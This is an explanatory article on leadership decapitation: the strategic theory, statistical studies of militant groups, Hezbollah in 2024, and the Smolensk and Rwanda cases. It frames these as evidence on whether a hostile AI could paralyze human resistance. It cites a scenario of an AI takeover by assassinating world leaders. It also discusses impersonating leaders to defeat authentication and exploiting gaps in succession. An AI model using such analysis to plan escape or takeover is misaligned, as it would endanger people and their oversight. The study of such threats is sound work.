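# Leadership decapitation and organized human resistance to a hostile AI

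## What would it mean to paralyze resistance by removing its leaders?

Leadership decapitation is the removal of an organization's leaders to weaken, paralyze or destroy it. States have tried it against enemy governments, insurgents and terrorist groups, which have been the most frequent targets since the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Leadership Decapitation*, a study of counterterrorism policy, Jordan counted 1,276 arrests and killings of terrorist leaders between 1970 and 2016.

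Attacking a state's leaders is attractive because it takes less effort than fighting everyone they direct. A state may have millions of soldiers and workers, while the people who direct them would fit in a few buildings. J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer who fought in the First World War, compared an army's command to a brain and argued that if the brain stops working, the body stops too. He wanted to disable an army quickly by attacking its command instead of wearing it down through many small losses. Venable (2020) traces the idea from Fuller to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned theorist. Fadok (1995), in *John Boyd and John Warden*, calls the intended result strategic paralysis. The attacker strikes at the enemy's physical and mental ability to run a war, aiming to disable him without destroying him, and expects his will to fail as a consequence. Warden, a US Air Force colonel,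 drew the enemy as five concentric rings, with fielded forces on the outside and leadership at the center, and told planners to target the leadership.

Unlike a body, an organization can appoint a new head, and its other parts can think. Fadok himself saw the second difficulty and expected that networks of semi-independent units, cooperating directly with one another, would make top-down command a less rewarding target.

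Writers on AI risk have applied the idea to a hostile AI, meaning an AI system, or many acting together, that pursues its own goals against people and resists attempts to stop it. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used scenarios to examine how well the US government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. In one scenario, a company automates its own AI research and loses control of the system, which then attempts a takeover. They first describe a takeover by engineered pandemic and call that particular story quite unlikely. They then suggest that such a capable system could make more sophisticated plans, perhaps by building nanomachines that could "simultaneously assassinate most human leaders" and then defeat human militaries. Wasil and colleagues say in a note that the takeover story is only an illustration, and they give no probability for the killing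 of the leaders and no argument that people would stop resisting afterwards. If anything, their story suggests that resistance would continue, since the machines still have armies to defeat after the leaders are dead.

No AI system has tried to paralyze human resistance by removing its leaders, so the evidence on whether decapitation works comes from conflicts among people. Interpreting that evidence requires care about what "removal", "leader" and "works" mean.

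### Killing, capture, isolation and impersonation

Jordan restricts decapitation to arrest and killing, but military writers use the word more broadly. *Decapitation Operations* (Hyder, 2004), a monograph by a US Navy officer, borrows the political scientist Robert Pape's definition, "strikes against key leadership and telecommunication facilities", and adds that nobody has to die. Often the attacker wants only to isolate the leaders so that they have no one left to command. This was the aim of the American air campaign against Iraq in 1991. *Decapitation strikes* (Miller) quotes Pape's account, in which the planners hoped that bombing a small number of political and economic targets would cut Saddam Hussein's regime off from its means of control and cause it to fall or stop functioning. Pape judged the plan a complete failure.

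Impersonation is a fourth form, absent from both Pape's and Jordan's definitions. The adversary issues orders in the name of a leader who may be dead, imprisoned or unaware. This succeeds only if the orders pass authentication, the checks subordinates use to confirm who sent them.

The four forms differ in how visible they make the vacancy, which probably matters more than how violent they are. Once a leader is known to be dead, a deputy knows to take over. Capture is less clear, because the leader is still alive and the captor may be able to question him or press him to order a surrender. With isolation, subordinates hear nothing and cannot tell whether the leader is dead, a cable has been cut or he has decided to wait. A deputy may also have no right to take command while the leader is alive. Impersonation hides the vacancy completely, so nobody has a reason to fill it.

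### What different leaders supply

Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)*, identifies inspiration and operational direction as the two things a leader provides that no one else in the organization can provide, or provide as well. He writes about terrorist groups, but the division applies fairly well to the political and military leaders of states.

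Political leaders give resistance legitimacy and mobilize people to join it. Organized resistance, in which many people follow a shared plan or shared orders, faces what economists call a collective action problem. Everybody benefits if it succeeds, but the people who take part bear the danger, so each person has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Freeman argues that a leader who is charismatic, or who has a persuasive account of who the enemy is and what must be done, can get people to act anyway. In a state, much of this power belongs to the office, so citizens will obey a lawful president they voted against.

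Even a militant group can shift authority from its leader to the leader's position. In the review roundtable that opens with Tankel's *No Silver Bullets*, Craig Whiteside, who studies the Islamic State, describes how the group did this. It wrote down the qualifications for its top position. When American forces killed its caliph, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in 2019, it announced a successor under an assumed name, and none of its outlying provinces renounced their allegiance.

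Military leaders coordinate the use of force. Freeman's list of operational tasks includes strategy (whether to use violence at all), the choice of targets and timing, recruitment, money, supply, training and alliances. An organization that loses the people who do this work may keep all its fighters and their motivation, but still attack the wrong targets at the wrong time.

Technical leaders have no real counterpart in Freeman's scheme. They have the knowledge and access needed to detect a fault or an intrusion, shut a system down, or repair it. Wasil and colleagues note that researchers at AI companies are often among the first to notice a new capability or a warning sign. Their plan for the first 48 hours of an emergency is for the government to halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights (the learned parameters, which in some cases let whoever copies them run the system),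 and bring AI and security experts together. A president can order the halt but would need engineers to carry it out, and an engineer who knows how may lack the authority to act alone. In their scenario, the worried employees do not know whom in government to contact, so technical and political leaders lack a working connection even before an attack.

One person can supply several of these things, and that person is the most valuable target. Freeman expects decapitation to do the most damage where a single leader both inspires the members and runs the operations, as in a young cult, and the least where the organization has made both functions routine.

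### From disruption to collapse

The mildest outcome is disruption, a temporary loss of speed, skill or coordination. Hyder considers it the effect planners of a decapitation operation are most likely to want. He ranks destruction of the targeted system as the least likely effect, possible mainly where the system is extremely dependent on its leader.

A change of policy under a successor goes further, because the organization still works but now does something else. Attackers often expect this change but don't get it. Hosmer (2001), in *Operations Against Enemy Leaders*, a RAND Corporation study of some 24 cases since the Second World War, found that a leader's death frequently left policy unchanged because the second rank was competent and just as committed. Removing a leader can also make a movement more militant, as happened when France hijacked the aircraft of the Algerian independence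 leader Ahmed Ben Bella. An attacker who wants a surrender also needs a living leader with the authority to give one. Hosmer considers an American proposal to bomb the Imperial Palace in Tokyo and thinks that killing Emperor Hirohito might have delayed Japan's surrender considerably.

A paralyzed organization still exists and has the means to act, but it cannot decide or coordinate. If it collapses instead, it stops functioning or breaks into parts that no longer act together. Collapse is worse for the organization but can be less convenient for the attacker, because the fragments may keep fighting separately and no one is left to negotiate with. Paralysis would be enough for an adversary that fears only coordinated resistance.

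Removing a leader can also strengthen an organization. According to Jordan, a killing may harden the members' resolve or win them sympathy from the people around them.

### Why a dead leader is often reported as a defeated organization

Public statements often conflate three claims: that the operation removed its target, that the organization is weaker as a result, and that the attacker is closer to its goal. Only the first is easy to check, and it is usually known before the other two.

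Among Jordan's examples, President Bush announced a "severe blow" to al-Qaeda after an American air strike killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006. When Zarqawi's successor died in 2010, the Obama administration spoke of a "major setback". After the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011, the State Department wrote that al-Qaeda was on a path of decline that would be difficult to reverse. Al-Qaeda went on to gain more affiliates. The officials were not wrong about the first claim, since some disruption very likely did follow, but they were predicting the second and third from it. Pape made the same distinction after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader in 2026, writing that in nationalist conflicts decapitation often works tactically but fails strategically.

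Scholars have trouble with the second claim too, because they need a measure of weakness and the number of attacks is the easiest to use. Whiteside criticizes Jordan on this point in the roundtable that Tankel introduced. Jordan's figures, from a widely used database, give al-Qaeda in Iraq 68 attacks in 2005 and 5 in 2006, the year of al-Zarqawi's death. Taken alone, that drop would make the air strike that killed him look very successful. But Whiteside's archive holds 1,104 media statements by the movement from 2006, and more than 90% of them claim at least one attack. He agrees with Jordan's broader conclusion that removing leaders has limited effect, and thinks better data would have supported it more strongly. Still, a discrepancy that large is a good reason to check exactly what researchers counted in any study of decapitation.

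### The chain of conditions

Removing a resistance's leaders paralyzes it only if five conditions all hold. The attacker must be able to find and reach the leaders, and must remove them faster than the organization replaces them. The organization must depend on those leaders, and their subordinates must not act without orders. Finally, the gap in leadership must last long enough for the attacker's purpose.

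The chance that all five conditions hold is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. To take an invented figure, if each had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice the conditions are far from independent. A group built around one man is likely to depend on him, to be slow to replace him and to be unused to acting without him, so several conditions tend to hold or fail together.

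Most attempts to remove enemy leaders used to fail at finding and reaching them. By Hosmer's count, only one American attempt to eliminate a senior enemy leader by direct attack had succeeded by early 2001, the shooting down of Admiral Yamamoto's aircraft in 1943. The targets had elaborate security and moved into civilian neighborhoods or hardened shelters when threatened, and American officials limited the means they were willing to use. The record has since improved, with American troops capturing Saddam Hussein in 2003 and a Navy team killing bin Laden in 2011. But the hunt for bin Laden alone went on for almost a decade after the September 11 attacks. To paralyze a government, an attacker would presumably have to reach many people at nearly the same time, before the survivors took precautions.

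How much of the time a post stands empty depends on how quickly its holders are removed and how quickly they are replaced. Suppose each leader lasts thirty days on average before an attacker removes him. If the organization needs three days to install a successor, the post is empty about 9 percent of the time; if it needs thirty days, the post is empty half the time. Bin Laden died at the start of May 2011, and al-Qaeda did not replace him with Ayman al-Zawahiri until June. A successor may lack the old leader's skill or contacts, but he may also be better at the job. Whiteside credits the low-profile Iraqi who succeeded al-Zarqawi, a controversial foreigner, with helping to turn a loose front into a structured organization.

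An organization depends less on its leaders as it ages and grows. In Freeman's account, new members never meet the founder, so the organization has to preserve his message in texts, symbols and ceremonies, and it divides his work among departments. After that, no single person is critical. An organization depends little on its leaders from the beginning if the grievance is plain to everyone. Freeman's example is Northern Ireland, where Irish Catholics needed no innovative thinker to persuade them to resist after a British operation in the Falls area of Belfast in 1970.

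Killing leaders also fails to paralyze subordinates who already act without orders. Freeman cites the Animal Liberation Front, which preaches "leaderless resistance", and the outer cells of al-Qaeda, which many experts believed had no ties of command, training or money to the leadership in Pakistan. Such cells may still duplicate each other's efforts or get in each other's way, so an attacker who fails to stop resistance can still make it much less organized.

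How long the gap must last depends on what the attacker means to do with it. Fadok allows that the effects of strategic paralysis may be short-term or long-term, as the attacker's wider strategy requires. An attacker who wants a border undefended for one night needs a few hours of confusion, and disruption may be enough. Ruling the population afterwards would require the confusion to last for years, while millions of people have strong reasons to choose new leaders.

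## Do militant groups fall apart when their leaders are removed?

Most of the statistical evidence on decapitation comes from militant groups. Governments have been killing and arresting the leaders of hundreds of these groups for decades, so researchers can compare groups that lost a leader with groups that didn't. Jordan, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, finds that losing a leader rarely destroys a group. Bryan Price, a US Army officer, and Patrick Johnston of the RAND Corporation disagreed with her in separate studies published in *International Security* in 2012. The three agree more than their conclusions suggest, and much of their remaining disagreement comes from counting different things.

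### How many groups collapsed

Jordan's first study, *When Heads Roll* (2009), covers 298 killings and arrests of leaders in 96 organizations between 1945 and 2004. An incident counted as a success only if the group then stayed inactive for two years. The success rate was 17 percent, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*.

The 17 percent rate is per incident, and a group can lose many leaders but usually collapses only once. Seventeen percent of the 298 incidents is about 51. If each of those 51 involved a different group, more than half of the 96 groups collapsed after losing a leader. The true share is lower if some groups lost several leaders shortly before collapsing, but it could still be well above 17 percent.

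Groups also differed widely from the average. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010), groups with fewer than 25 members fell apart 54 percent of the time after losing a leader, compared with 9 percent for groups with more than 10,000 members. Nearly a third of groups under ten years old dissolved, but none aged forty or more did. Fewer than 5 percent of religious groups collapsed, compared with a third of groups with a political ideology such as Marxism.

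Jordan's most surprising result was that 70 percent of the groups that kept their leaders collapsed, a higher rate than among the groups that lost one. She took this as a sign that decapitation may keep some groups alive. But differences in how long groups last could also explain the result. The police have less time to find the leader of a group that breaks up after six months than of one that lasts thirty years, so short-lived groups tend to end up among those that never lost a leader. Unless the researcher corrects for this, losing a leader will look harmless, or even good for the group.

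### How losing a leader changes a group's chance of ending

In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Price (2012) dealt with the timing problem by following 207 groups from 65 countries year by year between 1970 and 2008. To exclude groups that had committed only minor acts, such as throwing paint, he generally required at least four attacks, one of them fatal. He dated each group from its first attack to its last, and counted it as ended once two years had passed without another.

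He measured the effect on each group's hazard rate. This is the rate at which groups of a given age end, counting only those that have survived to that age. If 100 groups reach their fifth year and 6 of them end during it, the hazard for that year is about 6 percent. Price used a standard model from medical research, in which the hazard of group *i* at age *t* is

h_i(t) = h_0(t) × exp(β′x_i)

Here h_0(t) is the baseline hazard at age t, x_i is a list of the group's features (such as whether it has allies or has lost its leader), and β is the list of weights for those features. Each feature multiplies the baseline by a number called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 means the feature has no effect, and a ratio of 0.5 means the group is half as likely to end at any given age. A group counts as having lost its leader only from the year of the loss, so its earlier years count as years with its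 leader in place.

Price didn't know how long the effect of losing a leader lasts, so he tested effects lasting one year, two years and permanently. The hazard ratio was between 3.6 and 6.7, so a group with a 6 percent hazard would have one of roughly 22 to 40 percent after losing its leader. The effects of killing and capturing leaders did not differ reliably, and large groups fared no better than small ones, contrary to what Jordan had found.

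The effect faded with time. In the version of the model that allows for this, the hazard ratio is exp(2.17 − 0.073*t*), with *t* in years. It starts near 8.8 and halves about every nine and a half years. Price says that after about twenty years the loss of a leader may have no effect. The formula still gives a ratio of about 2 at that point, so he presumably means that the margin of error is by then wide enough to include no effect. He also describes *t* in two ways, as the age of the group and as the years since it lost its leader. His advice to governments to strike early in a group's life depends on the first definition.

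The raw counts show a smaller difference than the ratios. Of the 131 groups that lost a leader, 93 (71 percent) had ended by 2008, compared with 44 (58 percent) of the 76 that never lost one. Only 40 of the 131 (30 percent) ended within two years of the loss, which is fairly close to what Jordan found with her two-year test. Price objects to the two-year deadline. He compares it to judging chemotherapy by how the patient feels during treatment, and argues that a policy can work even if it takes longer than two years.

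Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, which covers both the Price and Johnston studies, replied that the other 70 percent needs explaining. If a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else has probably happened to it since. This objection seems fair against Price's permanent version of the effect, but less so against his one-year version, which also gave a high ratio.

### Why governments' choice of targets distorts the results

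The effect of removing a leader is hard to measure because groups don't lose their leaders at random. A government may hunt hardest for the leaders of growing groups, which will make removal seem to strengthen groups. It may also find leaders most easily when a group is already failing and its members have begun to inform on each other, so removal will seem to destroy groups that would have collapsed anyway. The Sri Lankan army killed Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers, in May 2009 while it was overrunning the last land his forces held. The war ended at once, but his death was more a result of the defeat than a cause of it.

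Price tried to avoid this problem by studying leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since no government chose when they died. Groups that lost a leader this way were about 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that didn't. The result is suggestive, particularly since a group whose leader has cancer can plan for his death. But Price had at most 16 such cases, no group ended in the year its leader died, and the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

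*Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012) compares governments' successful and failed attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders. Governments may choose when to try, but if success depends on luck, the groups whose leaders escaped show what would have happened to the other groups if their leaders had escaped too.

Johnston found 118 attempts to remove guerrilla leaders in 90 wars between 1975 and 2003, of which 46 succeeded. In a typical year, a war in his sample had about a 9 percent chance of ending, and the government had about a 5 percent chance of winning it. Compared with a failed attempt, removing the leader raised the chance that the war ended that year by about 27 percentage points and the chance of a government victory by about 32 points. Johnston calls this a sizable advantage but no silver bullet. In his simplest comparison, when the government removed the leader, about 32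 percent of the wars ended that year and the rest continued.

His results on violence deserve less confidence than his results on how wars ended, because they depend heavily on the controls. When he controls for region and for the method of attack, removing a leader is associated with roughly 86 percent fewer deaths and half as many attacks in the same year. Without those controls, neither effect is distinguishable from zero, and the estimate for attacks is a slight increase. The results on how wars ended hardly changed when he added the controls.

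Failed attempts might also have hurt the government by angering people, which would make successful ones look more effective than they were. Johnston checked this by adding years without any attempt to the comparison, matched on features such as the country's wealth. Failed attempts made almost no difference to the outcome, while successful ones still raised the chance of the war ending by about 28 percentage points.

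### How much of a failed attempt is luck?

Some attempts to kill leaders clearly succeed or fail by luck. Johnston describes a Russian attempt on the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev that failed because Dudayev's travel plans changed at the last minute. In 1916, agents of the American general John Pershing poisoned the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa's coffee, and Villa drank at least half of it but recovered.

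Johnston also tested whether successful and failed attempts happened in similar circumstances, as they should have if luck decides which attempts succeed. He compared how democratic the government was, the country's income and population, the size of its military, how high the terrain was, and how far the fighting was from the capital. Only population differed noticeably, and even that difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

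None of these features measures who was winning. A group's strength can change in months, while a country's income and the height of its mountains change very little during a war. So the test could come out well even if governments mostly caught leaders whose groups were already collapsing. Johnston's list of successful removals includes Prabhakaran, whose group was collapsing when he was killed.

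Success rates also varied a lot with the method. Raids and sweeps removed the leader in 64 percent of cases, shootings in 44 percent, combat operations in 32 percent and bombings in 29 percent. A raid on a leader's camp generally requires good information and troops who can reach the camp, and a government that has both is probably already doing well against the group. Johnston's estimates barely change when he controls for the method, which in effect compares raids with other raids, but some raids may still have had better informants than others. Johnston argues that leaders are less popular than outsiders assume, and notes that the tip often comes from a leader's own followers. A group whose members inform on their leader may soon collapse whether or not the raid succeeds.

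He left out rumored plots and operations in which the leader got away before the attempt began. This makes the comparison cleaner, because those escapes often reflect good security more than luck, but it also limits his estimate to attempts that came close. On balance, his comparison handles the selection problem better than any other in this debate. But if removal is easier against a group that is already losing, his estimates of 27 and 32 points are too high.

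### Why the three researchers still disagree

Price and Jordan studied terrorist groups, which attack civilians, while Johnston studied guerrilla wars. Many organizations, though far from all, fit both descriptions. In her review, Jordan suggests that the top leader may matter more in an insurgency, which would make Johnston more likely to find success because he counted only top leaders. Megan Stewart, a scholar of rebel government who took part in the roundtable that Tankel introduced, thinks the features that protect the groups Jordan found most resilient, such as popular support and a settled structure, are actually characteristics of insurgencies. If she's right, insurgencies should survive decapitation especially well, which makes Johnston's results harder to explain.

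The studies also define success differently. Jordan's first study required the group to be inactive for two years. Price also required two years of inactivity but let it begin at any time. Johnston counted it as a success if the war ended in the same calendar year as the attempt to remove the leader. That is a shorter window than the one he criticizes Jordan for using, but he also counted reductions in violence when the group didn't collapse.

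The comparison cases matter most. Jordan objects that Johnston's main analysis has no groups that kept their leaders throughout, and that a group which survived one failed attempt may have lost leaders at other times. Johnston's matched years only partly answer this, because he could match them only on things he could observe. For her 2019 book, Jordan assembled a much larger collection of killings and arrests, running to 2016, and reports that groups that lost leaders were no more likely to end than groups that didn't. But she left out failed attempts, so she cannot compare them with successful ones, which is the comparison that gives Johnston's study its value. None of the studies compared here analyzes a large sample of successes, failures and groups never attacked together over the whole period.

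Findings about age also apparently conflict. Jordan and Price both find that older groups withstand the loss of a leader better. Johnston finds a larger effect in wars that had lasted more than ten years (46 points, against 28 in shorter wars) and suggests that long wars make insurgents' morale easier to break. But he had only 27 observations from long wars, and he divided wars at ten years, while Jordan and Price found that the effect disappeared at about twenty. The age of a war is also not quite the same measure as the age of an organization.

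The studies also disagree about whether killing a leader works better than capturing one. In Johnston's data, killing a leader raised the chance of the war ending by about 38 percentage points, while capture had almost no measurable effect. Jordan's first study also found killing more effective against top leaders, possibly because a prisoner can still get messages out or give his followers a reason to rally. Against the second rank, it found arrest more effective. Price found no reliable difference between killing and capture.

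Individual cases don't settle much either. Johnston writes that the capture of Abimael Guzmán in 1992 crippled the Shining Path, a Maoist group in Peru, but Jordan dates the significant decline in its activity to the arrest of a later leader in 1999.

### What makes a group resilient

In her 2014 article *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, Jordan tried to explain why some groups survive the loss of their leaders. She stressed bureaucracy and support from the surrounding community, and in her 2019 book she added ideology. Bureaucracy and a deeply rooted ideology protect a group for much the same reasons that Freeman gives. A supportive community keeps providing recruits, money and shelter whoever is in charge.

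The leadership of Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, had survived 81 incidents of targeting, according to a review of Jordan's book (NDU Press, 2023). The review attributes this to the movement's bureaucracy, social services and community support.

Price expects most terrorist groups to be fragile when they lose a leader, for three reasons. They work in secret, so they avoid writing down how things are done, and a new leader inherits very little. They are violent, which he thinks draws members toward charismatic commanders. And their members are motivated by shared values instead of wages, so they need a leader who can inspire them. Jordan answers that Price never defines charisma, that some terrorist groups pay their members, and that al-Qaeda in Iraq kept extensive paperwork despite the risk. Her strongest point is that if every terrorist group were fragile for these reasons, far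 more of them would have collapsed.

Both descriptions fit some groups. Johnston's example of a fragile one is the Janatha Vimukthi Peramuna, a communist movement that rose against the Sri Lankan government in 1971 and again in 1987. Its leader, Rohana Wijeweera, planned its strategy and operations himself. Each time, the authorities captured him, his subordinates could not carry out his plans, and the government quickly defeated the rising. The Armed Islamic Group in Algeria was much harder to stop. It appears five times on Johnston's list of successful removals between 1992 and 2002, so it found a new leader at least four times during a civil war.

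The results conflict most sharply on religion. Jordan finds religious groups among the most resilient. Price finds them about 77 percent less likely than nationalist groups to end in general, but almost five times as likely to end after losing a leader. He suggests this is because religious leaders interpret the group's goals for its members. Only 19 of the 53 religious groups in his data had ended, 16 of them after a government killed or captured the leader, so a few cases could change the result. Johnston, whose data include ten removals of Islamist leaders, finds no reliable difference between Islamist and other insurgencies.

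Outside conditions also matter. In Price's data, groups with allies were up to 52 percent less likely to end, and groups fighting richer states were more likely to end. Jordan's book also reports that groups decline faster in richer countries. Whiteside, in the roundtable, adds that the United States has always used other measures alongside hunting leaders, including freezing assets, trying to end state sponsorship of terrorist groups and fighting large counterinsurgency wars. If a group declines under all of this, it's hard to say how much the loss of its leader contributed.

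A group that survives the loss of its leader may still be unable to fight in a coordinated way. Johnston sees little evidence that breaking into cells makes a group harder to defeat. He thinks it may well weaken the group, because cells that cannot easily move or communicate will find it much harder to organize large, sophisticated attacks. Jordan partly agrees. In her case studies, groups that were already decentralized withstood the loss well, but she thinks the loss could weaken groups that it forces to decentralize. None of the three studies measures coordination directly. Their figures on deaths, attacks and survival would look much the same for one organization following a plan as for twenty cells acting independently.

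### When the violence gets worse

Some groups become more violent after losing a leader. In 1996 Israel assassinated Yahya Ayyash, the chief bomb maker of Hamas, and the four bus bombings that followed killed more than fifty people. Jordan, who cites the case in her review, argues that groups carry out such attacks both for revenge and to prove to supporters and enemies that they can still operate. The attacks require only a few willing people.

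Jordan's first study compared three groups in more detail. Removing leaders made little difference to the damage done by FARC, the Marxist guerrillas in Colombia. Hamas and the Basque separatists of ETA responded with more attacks or deadlier ones. In her 2019 data, the rise appears among the most active groups. She notes that other researchers have found groups attacking civilians more often afterward. In 2009 she suggested that younger, more radical men often take over, which would explain this. Killing a leader who had been restraining his fighters also ends that restraint.

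Attacks can also become more frequent but less deadly. Johnston cites the political scientist Daniel Byman's observation that this happened after Israel killed Hamas members. One would expect this pattern if the group kept its willing recruits but lost the people who knew how to build bombs and plan operations.

Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann of the New America Foundation, cited in Jordan's review, counted 118 American drone strikes in 2010 alone. Such strikes are only an indirect test of whether militant groups fall apart without their leaders, because most of those in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia hit lower-level fighters. They also killed civilians, though researchers disagree about how many. Christine Fair thinks the usual estimates for Pakistan are grossly exaggerated, while David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum think the toll was high and the anger it caused mattered. Where militancy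 grew after a strike, the cause could be the loss of a commander, the civilian deaths, or both.

Price's reasoning implies that drug cartels should replace their leaders easily, because they pay people and the business remains profitable whoever runs it. He cites research concluding that assassinations fail to break them up. Mexico's experience suggests that trying can lead to much more violence. From the end of 2006 the government of President Felipe Calderón targeted cartel leaders, and the number of homicides in the country roughly tripled between 2007 and 2011. Several large cartels split, and the pieces fought each other and their rivals for territory. The government also sent the army into the streets at the same time, so the removal of leaders can't account for the whole increase. But the drug trade continued, and the violence around it seems to have become less organized.

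### Hezbollah in 2024

Nearly all of these figures describe groups that lost one leader at a time and whose members could still communicate afterward. By contrast, Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement backed by Iran, lost most of its top command and much of its communications within about two weeks.

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had given its members exploded across Lebanon, and many of its hand-held radios exploded the next day. Israel had sabotaged both. The blasts killed dozens of people, including children, and injured about three thousand. On September 20, an Israeli air strike in Beirut killed Ibrahim Aqil, a senior commander, and other leaders of the Radwan force, the group's best troops. A week later Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah for 32 years, and in early October it killed Hashem Safieddine, his expected successor.

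Hezbollah survived Nasrallah's death, as the statistical record suggested it would. It was about forty years old and had tens of thousands of members, its own schools and clinics, seats in parliament and strong support among Lebanese Shia. Even so, its leadership was in disarray for weeks. Naim Qassem, Nasrallah's longtime deputy, promised on television three days after the death that the group would fight on, but it didn't name him leader until October 29.

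Hezbollah never carried out the largest operations it had prepared for. Israeli planners had expected barrages of thousands of rockets a day and raids into northern Israel by the Radwan force. The loss of commanders very likely contributed, but so did Israeli air strikes on launchers and storage sites, and Iran may have wanted to hold back the best missiles. Smaller operations continued. Local units fought the Israeli troops who entered southern Lebanon in early October. On October 13 a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers at a base near Binyamina, well inside Israel, and on November 24 the group fired around 250 rockets and other projectiles in one day. Units that already had weapons and orders and knew the ground could apparently do a good deal without direction from Beirut.

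Hezbollah's policy changed as well. Nasrallah had insisted that the group would keep firing until the war in Gaza stopped, but on November 27 it accepted a ceasefire while that war went on. In June 2025 it stayed out of the war between Israel and Iran, its main patron, a decision that would have surprised most observers before 2024. The killings don't fully explain this caution, because Hezbollah had also lost its supply route through Syria when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2025 the Lebanese government told its army to draw up a plan for disarming the group, and Hezbollah refused to cooperate. That November Israel killed its chief of staff, Haytham Ali Tabatabai. By then Hezbollah had a functioning chain of command again, though its new commanders were also targets for Israel. It went into 2026 much weaker but still armed.

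## What happens when a state suddenly loses many of its leaders?

Hezbollah lost its commanders in the middle of a war, so it's hard to say how much of its later weakness came from their deaths. The same is true of most states that lose many leaders at once, because they are usually losing a war too. Accidents such as plane crashes largely avoid this problem, since they have little to do with how strong the country is. Some bombings nearly avoid it as well, because who was in the room was a matter of luck.

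### The Smolensk air crash

On April 10, 2010, a Polish air force jet crashed in fog near Smolensk, Russia, killing all 96 people aboard. They were traveling to commemorate the Polish prisoners whom the Soviet secret police murdered at Katyn in 1940. The dead included President Lech Kaczyński, the heads of the central bank and the National Security Bureau, three deputy ministers and 18 members of parliament. FlightGlobal reported that Poland also lost the chief of its general staff and the heads of its air force, army, navy, special forces and joint operational headquarters.

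The speaker of parliament, Bronisław Komorowski, became acting president the same day. *Poland Reels After Leader Dies in Plane Crash* (Hoch, 2010) noted that he had been due to run against Kaczyński that autumn. Nobody tried to stop the dead president's rival from taking office. The generals' deputies took over their duties, and FlightGlobal found no immediate disruption to the chain of command. The deputy who took over the air force ran it for forty days, until Komorowski appointed a permanent commander on May 20. Komorowski won the presidential election on July 4 and resigned as speaker four days later. The acting presidency passed that day to the speaker of the Senate and then, within hours, to the new speaker of the lower house, and the country carried on as normal despite having three acting presidents in one day.

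Poland was also lucky in who was not on the plane. Kaczyński (2010), a policy researcher with the same surname as the president, pointed out that executive power lies mainly with the prime minister and cabinet, and that no sitting minister was aboard. Prime Minister Donald Tusk had attended a separate ceremony at Katyn three days earlier. Poland was also not under attack, so the crash did not show how well the deputies would have commanded in a war.

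Many officials were flying with the people who were supposed to replace them, according to The Aviationist's *Poland Introduces New Aircraft, Changes Its VIP Airlift Regulations* (2017). A deputy can't take over if he dies in the same crash, so this was a common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats several safeguards at once. Stanisław Koziej, a former head of the National Security Bureau, told the Polish Press Agency that no rule had prohibited them from flying together and that people had probably relied on common sense. TVP World, which carried his remarks, reports that the two most senior people in the state may no longer share a plane, nor may more than half of the cabinet.

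Some of the damage took longer to appear. The army's commander, Tadeusz Buk, had prepared troops for Afghanistan and served there and in Iraq, and promoting a deputy could not replace that experience. The crash also made Polish politics more bitter. The president's twin brother, Jarosław Kaczyński, who leads the Law and Justice party, has long blamed the Kremlin and accused Tusk's government of helping to hide the truth.

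Poland replaced the leaders it lost in the Smolensk air crash within hours but was still arguing about their deaths sixteen years later. In November 2026 Polish prosecutors published the conclusions of 22 experts from six countries, who found no evidence of an explosion. LB.ua's *Міжнародні експерти назвали причину Смоленської катастрофи* (2026) reports that the crew descended at 7 to 9 meters per second instead of about 5, and that Russian controllers gave them wrong information about their course and height. Kaczyński, the late president's brother, rejected the findings, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Kreml neodpálil letadlo s polským prezidentem. Jeho bratr tomu nechce věřit*. The experts had no access to the wreckage, which Russia refuses to return. ČT24's *Nehoda, která víří konspirace. Smolensk dál štěpí Polsko* quotes a correspondent as saying that belief in a plot grew most in the summer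 of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Two presidents on one aircraft

On the evening of April 6, 1994, missiles shot down a jet as it prepared to land at Kigali, the capital of Rwanda. All twelve people aboard died, including President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda, President Cyprien Ntaryamira of Burundi and the chief of staff of the Rwandan army. Investigators still disagree about who fired the missiles. Some blame Hutu extremists who opposed Habyarimana's peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army, and others blame the rebels.

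Rwanda still had a lawful head of government, Prime Minister Agathe Uwilingiyimana, a moderate Hutu. But the defense minister was abroad, and Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, who ran his office, took charge of a meeting of senior officers that night. Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general commanding the United Nations force, told the officers that the prime minister now had authority. Bagosora refused to deal with her. The next morning soldiers murdered her, along with the president of the constitutional court and several other opposition politicians. They also killed ten Belgian peacekeepers whom Dallaire had sent to protect her.

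By April 9, hard-line politicians had sworn in an interim government. Over about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and ordinary citizens killed between 500,000 and a million people, most of them Tutsi.

Rwanda's government kept functioning during these months. Officials passed orders down from the capital through prefects and mayors, and much of the killing depended on their cooperation. The prefect of Butare in the south, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, refused, and his prefecture stayed fairly calm for almost two weeks. Then the interim government dismissed him, and large massacres began within days. The new rulers later had him killed. Removing one leader did a great deal to end organized resistance in Butare, but the people who removed him already controlled the state and could appoint his replacement.

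It is uncertain how much of this Bagosora and his allies had planned. Extremists had armed militias and broadcast hatred of Tutsi long before April. In 2008 an international tribunal convicted Bagosora of genocide but did not find it proven that he had conspired to commit it before the president died. The hard-liners could act without a complete plan as long as they had loyal troops in the capital and a few days in which no one else could give those troops orders.

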